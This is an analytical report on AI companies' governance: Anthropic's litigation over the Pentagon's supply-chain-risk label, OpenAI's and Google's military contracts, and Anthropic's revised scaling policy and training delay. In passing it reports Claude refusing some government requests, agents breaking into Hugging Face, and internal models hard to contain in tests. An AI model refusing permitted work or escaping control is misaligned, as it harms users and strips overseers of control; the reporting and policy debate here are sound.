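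The government's own conduct was some of the strongest evidence against its claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own software. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Officials who feared sabotage were unlikely to have done either.

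Lin's final ruling left the department free to choose another supplier. It also protected Anthropic from being punished for criticizing the government. The reasoning didn't depend on Anthropic's stated purpose or its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC), so an ordinary software company could have made the same arguments.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the government

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic to Anthropic from the start, refusing in April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the supply of AI during "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, suggested that AI's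 unpredictability and the department's distrust of its supplier might justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On September 25 the judges ruled against Anthropic, two to one. Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The contract had also caused a dispute over whether the military could use Claude in an operation overseas. The majority concluded from this that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US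 government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On free speech, the majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

The courts disagreed partly because the two laws differ. Section 4713 does not require an adversary, and it covers a person who might "manipulate" a product as well as one who might sabotage it. Its wording therefore fits a supplier that openly follows its own principles more easily than section 3252's does. The courts also disagreed about facts. Lin knew that Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but she gave this little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix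 the problem.

They disagreed most sharply over motive, and the facts can support both views because Anthropic refused the clause and criticised it publicly at the same time. Lin's view is more convincing for the president's order and Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which went far beyond protecting military systems. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure, for which the department had a more plausible security reason. Even so, Notice & Comment points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

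Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026), Kevin Frazier also criticises the majority's reading, arguing that it relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described different threats.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision on the request had been reported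 by early December.

For now, the department is allowed to keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. At a hearing in July, a government lawyer told Lin that the department expected to finish removing Claude by September 30 (Parloff, 2026, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*). Anthropic's lawyer said at the same hearing that most other agencies were still working with the company and that two had paused contracts.

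### OpenAI's agreement

Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge* that OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. Altman said the agreement reflected two principles: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force. Anthropic's two bans covered the same subjects, so it was unclear at first why the department had accepted OpenAI's terms after refusing Anthropic's.

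OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, a term Anthropic had rejected. The contract barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Critics feared that the Pentagon could later loosen this limit by changing its own policy. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood when it signed. It also said that it would run the models only on cloud servers, keep its own safety software in place and involve staff with security clearances.

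These technical controls could prevent some misuse that a contract alone would not. But Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" was "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the department had said was "just straight up lies". He had an interest in saying so, since Anthropic had just lost the business.

Many users objected to OpenAI's deal. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on February 28 as on the day before, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps. A one-day jump is weak evidence of how many users left for good. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned. She said the company had announced the deal before defining its safeguards, and called this a governance problem.

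Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In a California court, 38 employees of major AI companies sided with Anthropic, warning that the government's actions would "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood the technology.

Within days Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and that the deal had looked opportunistic. The company and the department added a ban on intentionally using OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Altman also said that the department's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), could not use the models without a further change to the contract. The word "intentionally" leaves room for accidental surveillance of Americans, but the new text was clearer than the old. Customers and staff obtained these changes in less than a week, although they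 had no legal claim on OpenAI's mission.

OpenAI does not appear to have said whether those responsible for its mission, including the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), reviewed the agreement before the company signed it. Putting models on a classified military network could reasonably fall within the committee's remit. If the directors treated the deal as a safety and security issue, they had to consider only the mission in deciding on it. The OpenAI Charter's commitment to avoid harmful uses of AI applied either way, but the Charter does not specify which military uses are harmful.

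### Whether the mission explains Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic told Lin's court that removing the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The lawsuit gave Anthropic an incentive to describe a contract dispute this way, but the company had also just risked far more than a $200 million agreement to keep the limits.

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation does not settle whether the board should have accepted the Pentagon's clause, because its statement of purpose does not mention weapons or surveillance. A director could have argued that a democratic country's military needs the best AI, and that Anthropic could do more good by staying involved and advising the department. Delaware law would probably have protected the board whether it accepted or refused.

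The limits came from documents that management could change. Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for national security customers and had offered to relax them further. A year earlier, Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Nothing in Anthropic's corporate structure would have stopped Amodei from dropping his two bans.

No mission body seems to have made the decision either. Lin's account of the negotiations mentions Amodei and Sarah Heck, the head of policy, but not the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trustees may have given advice in private, but nothing public suggests that they had to press management to hold firm.

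Amodei's emails suggest a simpler reason: he thought Claude would make lethal mistakes. Any careful manufacturer might refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, whatever is in its certificate. This concern explains the ban on autonomous warfare better than the ban on surveillance. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but his main objection was that AI would make surveillance too powerful. In a January essay, he had called for "bright red lines" against such abuses in democracies.

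Anthropic probably held to its limits because its leaders believed in them and the mission made them easier to defend. Amodei could tell staff and investors that the company existed to make this kind of choice. He had also said so in public, so backing down would have been embarrassing. The comparison with OpenAI supports this reading. Both companies had promised to benefit humanity and said they opposed mass domestic surveillance, yet they responded differently to the same clause. The difference therefore came more from their leaders' judgement than from the wording of either mission.

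### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and wrote that decisions about the armed forces did not belong to "unelected tech executives". Katsas made the same point more calmly, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss Amodei. If every supplier set its own limits on military use, the military would have to plan around the moral views of several chief executives.

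The government gave specific reasons for this worry. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. An Anthropic executive had also asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The department took the question as a sign that the company might interfere, although Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The government's lawyer said that the army can take a rifle apart to check how a manufacturer built it, but cannot inspect an AI model in the same way.

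According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority's greatest concern was that models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. This is a good reason for the military to avoid a product with limits it cannot accept, but a weaker reason to punish the seller. Amodei had acknowledged that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. His lawyer pointed out that a real saboteur would have agreed to every term and then secretly tampered with the model.

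Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts part of this reply. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he writes that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but objects to a vital supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". His distinction supports ending the contract but not Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, which the government's lawyers conceded had no legal basis.

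Another objection is that "lawful" may not be a strict enough limit. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, argued in a brief to the D.C. Circuit that existing surveillance law is inadequate for AI. An official could buy data about millions of people and have a model combine it into detailed profiles without breaking laws that were written with human analysts in mind. Congress could close such gaps with more legitimacy than any company. Until it does, a supplier can refuse to take part, but its refusal is much weaker than a veto because the government can look for another supplier.

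The argument would be harder to defend if every leading company refused, because the military would then face a real limit that no voter had approved. But Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and the agreement with OpenAI showed that at least one was willing.

### What the dispute cost

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the designation. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

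These figures come from Anthropic, and the largest ones describe what would have happened if no court had intervened. The government pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue in the spring as evidence that the company had suffered little. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. But Anthropic's successful listing in November suggests that investors thought it could survive without the Pentagon. A smaller company, or one that depended mainly on defence contracts, might have had to give in.

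The designation also discouraged business that it did not ban. Government lawyers told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and even as a general tool for writing software for military systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Those assurances concerned section 3252, and after the D.C. Circuit's decision under the other law, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, as Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported. Dropping them may be easier for a cautious contractor than proving which projects used Claude.

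OpenAI gained a place on the Pentagon's classified network as Anthropic was losing its own. The agreement angered users and led at least one senior employee to resign, and OpenAI hurriedly amended it. Some of those users moved to Anthropic. Anthropic also gained a reputation for keeping its word, which may help it with business customers. Neither company has published figures that would show whether its gains outweighed its losses.

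Federal officials still wanted Anthropic's technology. By April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies do so. But *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) lists "Trump risk" among the three headline points of the company's October filing for its stock market listing. Investors who bought the shares therefore knew that Anthropic's limits on its products could provoke the government again, and they cannot force the company to drop those limits because the founders hold a majority of the votes.

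## Anthropic's changing commitments to pause development

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment it had held since 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them. That same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum over military uses of Claude. The timing looks like a coincidence, because the commitment had nothing to do with the Pentagon's demands. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training its next model, although it had no clear obligation to do so.

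### The promise of 2023

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the voluntary safety framework that Anthropic first published in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a dangerous weapon. If a model crossed one, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and model theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined because it did not yet know what such capable models would need.

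The commitment to pause followed from these rules. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outpaced its safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as covering deployment as well as development. The commitment applied regardless of what Anthropic's rivals did.

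Anthropic wanted the policy to act as a "forcing function", so that staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. It also hoped that other companies would copy the policy, and that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act. The first two hopes largely came true. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

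Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before 2026. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would no longer trigger stricter safeguards automatically, only more testing. Anthropic also lengthened one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six. But it added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and it kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

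### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the most demanding safeguards into its recommendations for the industry, and wrote of these, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The difference is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither a hostile state nor a malicious employee, including the chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promised ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and public reports on the results.

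Anthropic still committed to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. For now it defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
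- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic may well be roughly level with several rivals, at least one of which is less careful. In that situation, the most likely one, Anthropic has not promised to delay, however dangerous its model is. It now promises to slow down mainly if it pulls ahead, whereas OpenAI promised in its Charter to stop competing if a careful rival pulled ahead. Both promises depend on the company's own judgement of its competitors.

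| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause or delay | Its models outrun the required safeguards | Only in the two situations above |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | None | Decides whether the commitment applies |
| Safeguards for the most capable models | To be defined as ASL-4 and above | Recommended to the industry as a whole |
| Targets for safety work | Required safeguards | Public goals, which are "not hard commitments" |
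| Reporting on risk | Less systematic | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

The new reports are useful to outsiders. Anthropic promised to acknowledge in them when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models pose just as much. It would also have to explain why it thought the benefits justified going ahead. Readers can use these disclosures to criticise a decision, but they cannot point to a rule that would have required a different one.

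### The case for the change and the critics' answer

Anthropic gave three main reasons for changing its commitments. One was that the science of evaluation was too immature to show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

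Governments had also moved slowly, and federal policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. Finally, one company might not be able to achieve some of the higher safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

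Uncertain test results may justify rewriting a threshold, but they are a weak reason to drop the pause. When Anthropic was unsure in the past, it had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept doing so. Competition explains the change better. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

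This is a serious argument, but every company can make it, and if they all do, none of them will pause. It also has no obvious limit, since falling behind a reckless rival seems worse the more dangerous the technology becomes. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that many now expected it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. He asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

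Anthropic could reply that it changed the policy openly and before it needed to. It rejected the option of defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was sure to comply, which it considered contrary to the spirit of the policy. But the timing also supports the critics. Anthropic kept to the policy in 2025, when it could meet the requirements at what it called reasonable cost, and dropped the promise to stop before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have been ruinous. The old policy made Anthropic build safeguards it might otherwise have built later or not at all, but Anthropic does not list a pause among the policy's successes.

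### The board, the trust and the approval of changes

Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes to it. The board decides whether to approve them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), so the trustees can object to a change but cannot block it. Anthropic described the governance rules in version 3.0 as similar to the earlier ones, so the decision to drop the pause commitment probably went through the same steps. The company's announcement does not mention the board or the trust, and it is not publicly known whether any director or trustee objected.

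Version 3.0 gave the trustees one significant power, to withhold approval from some Risk Reports. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and then send it to the board and the trust. But the board and the trust must both approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that replaced the pause commitment, which is that competitors' models are already creating much of the danger.

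In practice, this power may have little effect. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each model, so a model could be on sale before the trustees consider the relevant report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy, would probably decide whether the argument about competitors played a major role. The board also need only consult the trust before removing the requirement. Anthropic revises the policy often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

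### From calls for coordination to a delay

In June, days after filing confidentially for a stock market listing, Anthropic publicly suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

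On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and feared that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

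Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He thought researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, and that even an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own.

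Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has the most to gain if everyone slows down together, so Amodei's proposal did not show that Anthropic would accept a loss.

In its registration statement of October 26, Anthropic was more cautious about acting alone. Mowshowitz concluded that, apart from the embedded evaluators, pacing was "not something they will do on their own". He also read the statement as saying that recursive self-improvement was the core of the business plan and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it. Yet Anthropic also warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk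 factors include human extinction*).

Five weeks later, and eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was slowing some of its own work. In his November 30 essay, Amodei described several measures:

- Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the learned settings that a thief would need to copy it.
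- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for misuse improved.
- It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.

According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he might extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

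### How much the delay slows AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thought this estimate was slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic is delaying only one training run, so its staff can continue their research and use any better methods they develop when the run begins.

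The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. In the group's model, this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

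These figures are uncertain, and they measure only delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the benefit could far exceed that of three extra days. The commercial cost could also be larger than estimated. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay can shrink a company's lead while doing little to slow the field.

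Lifland's group favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time for an international agreement, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He specified no test for deciding when that point had been reached, although his statement sounds stronger than the RSP.

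The law he proposes is closer to the old promise. He suggested "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic had required roughly this of itself in 2023, and he now wants the government to be able to impose it on every company. That would remove the competitive disadvantage that Anthropic cited when it gave up the commitment.

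### Why Anthropic slowed down

Anthropic's mission alone cannot explain both decisions, because its stated purpose was the same in February and November. But a company that took its mission seriously might still have changed course as the danger grew. Amodei's September account fits this explanation, since both of his reasons for slowing down concerned events after the February revision.

Pressure from staff had also grown. An Anthropic employee quit over safety days before the September essay, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside the company's headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his concerns, spoke at the protest. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months.

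On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

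Anthropic's staff have more leverage than most companies' employees because its reputation for caution helps it recruit and keep people. Amodei wrote in November that many of Anthropic's hires had joined because of its responsible practices. The measures he announced also addressed the employees' concerns fairly directly, by holding back new models and moving colleagues to safety work.

Politics could also have played a part. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) noted that the essay appeared less than a month after midterm elections marked by a voter backlash against AI, and that House Democrats had promised to prioritize regulation. California had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack two weeks before the essay. A company that expects new laws has reason to show legislators that it is responsible and to propose rules it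 can already meet.

Investors do not seem to have objected. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption may have contributed to the rise, so it is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Still, the rise suggests that the founders did not need their voting majority to protect the decision.

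Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances. The public evidence does not show which happened in November. Conviction, staff pressure and concern for reputation probably all contributed and strengthened one another.

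The date of the decision would help show whether outside pressure caused it. Amodei described it only as recent. If Anthropic's leaders made it before the elections and the Axios report, neither can have caused it. Records of what the board and trustees discussed would show whether anyone had to persuade management. The limit on staff's use of a new model is somewhat better evidence of conviction than the training delay, because outsiders would not have noticed if Anthropic had done nothing. But a company worried about lawsuits might have set the same limit after seeing OpenAI's agents escape.

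It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks and its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could help settle the question, since Amodei assigned them to check whether Anthropic keeps its commitments.

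January will be a better test of Anthropic's commitment, particularly if a competitor releases a stronger model while Anthropic is still dissatisfied with its safeguards. Extending the delay then would be much harder than announcing it was. If Anthropic restarts on time, outsiders will need to know what standard it set and whether it met that standard.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic hopes to formalise its new measures over time. How binding they would be depends largely on which document they appear in. Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet laws such as California's SB 53, under which a developer can be penalised for breaking its published framework. If Anthropic restored the promise to pause only in the RSP, staff and critics could cite it again, but the board could drop it as it did in February.

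## Google and xAI as companies without a binding mission

Anthropic's board could drop the pause commitment because it was part of a policy the company had written for itself. Google's published promises about AI are also self-written policies, and its parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. Elon Musk's xAI started with a public purpose in its legal documents but removed it after about 14 months.

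### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for more than $500 million. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. The public heard of the board only through a leak. DeepMind's leaders later confirmed that it existed and cited it as a sign that they took ethics seriously, but they would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. The Guardian asked both companies about the board several times and received only one on-the-record answer.

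The sale may also have included a stronger promise. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind until June 2026, quotes its co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying that the acquisition agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. The sellers could have sued to enforce such a term, but DeepMind's founders, who had the most reason to do so, had given up their company, and Hassabis now worked for Google. The agreement is not public, so it is unclear how long the term was meant to last or who could waive it.

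DeepMind's managers also spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that they had proposed a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofit groups. Neither option made financial sense for Google, which was still paying for a unit that made no profit. In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

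The managers wanted power that didn't depend on the owner's goodwill, similar to what OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust have. But they asked for it after selling the company, when only the owner could grant it. Anthropic's founders set up their trust while the company was still independent. Hassabis told his biographer that he had at first wanted a "trustless" way to ensure safety, but later focused on building trust with Google and having a seat "at the table" when safety questions came up.

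### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

Google's staff had more success in 2018. Google was developing AI to analyse drone footage for the US military under Project Maven. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to Digital Trends. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens resigned in protest the following month. Google reportedly agreed not to renew the contract, and on June 7 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven AI Principles and a list of applications the company would not pursue.

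In its AI principles, Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions, but also promised "a willingness to adapt our approach". He did not give anyone outside Google a say in later changes.

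In the same year, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, signed a separate public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

Project Nimbus showed the limits of Google's pledge. In 2021, while the pledge was in force, Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to Israel's public bodies. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular parts of the government. Google has said the work is not aimed at classified military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the contract gives Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers access to advanced AI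 tools. Both accounts could be true without a clear breach of the pledge, because the main purpose of a general cloud service is not to injure anyone.

### How Google dropped the pledge

On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the seven principles with three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It also dropped the list of applications it would not pursue. The announcement, Google's *Responsible AI*, does not mention that the list was removed. In it, Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote only that they were "updating" the principles. The post also covered the company's annual report on responsible AI and its framework for testing dangerous capabilities.

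They gave two kinds of reasons. The first was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had published their own standards. The second was that democracies should lead the global competition in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to build AI that "supports national security".

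The second reason is a fair argument for doing more military work, but it doesn't explain why Google also dropped its ban on surveillance that violates international norms, since a democracy can lead in AI without such surveillance. Google still promises to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to check that benefits substantially outweigh risks. But an outsider could have identified a weapons contract as a breach of the old list, whereas under the new test Google itself judges whether the benefits are large enough.

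Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner, who pointed out the discrepancy on an internal channel, argues that this contradicts the announcement. The most generous reading is that Hassabis meant the company's underlying values, but a reader who knew only the February post and the interview could easily have missed that the pledge was gone.

Five months after the change, the Pentagon chose Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The timing suggests a commercial motive for the change but doesn't prove one. Anthropic won the same kind of award while keeping its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

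### The classified contract of April 2026

After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, Google had to decide whether to accept the terms Anthropic had refused. On April 27, more than 560 employees published a letter urging Pichai to turn down such classified military work. Within hours, The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026) explains that the agreement amended Google's existing $200 million contract.

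The contract is not public, but The Information described its main terms. Both sides agreed that the system should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or direct autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". eWeek notes that Google has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, so it could do little if it disagreed with the Pentagon about what oversight was appropriate. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). On this point Google accepted looser terms than OpenAI did, although it had once promised to stay out of weapons.

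Google told reporters it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). In May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed Google among eight suppliers to the department's classified networks. Gemini, Google's main AI model, was already on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform when ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined in August (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

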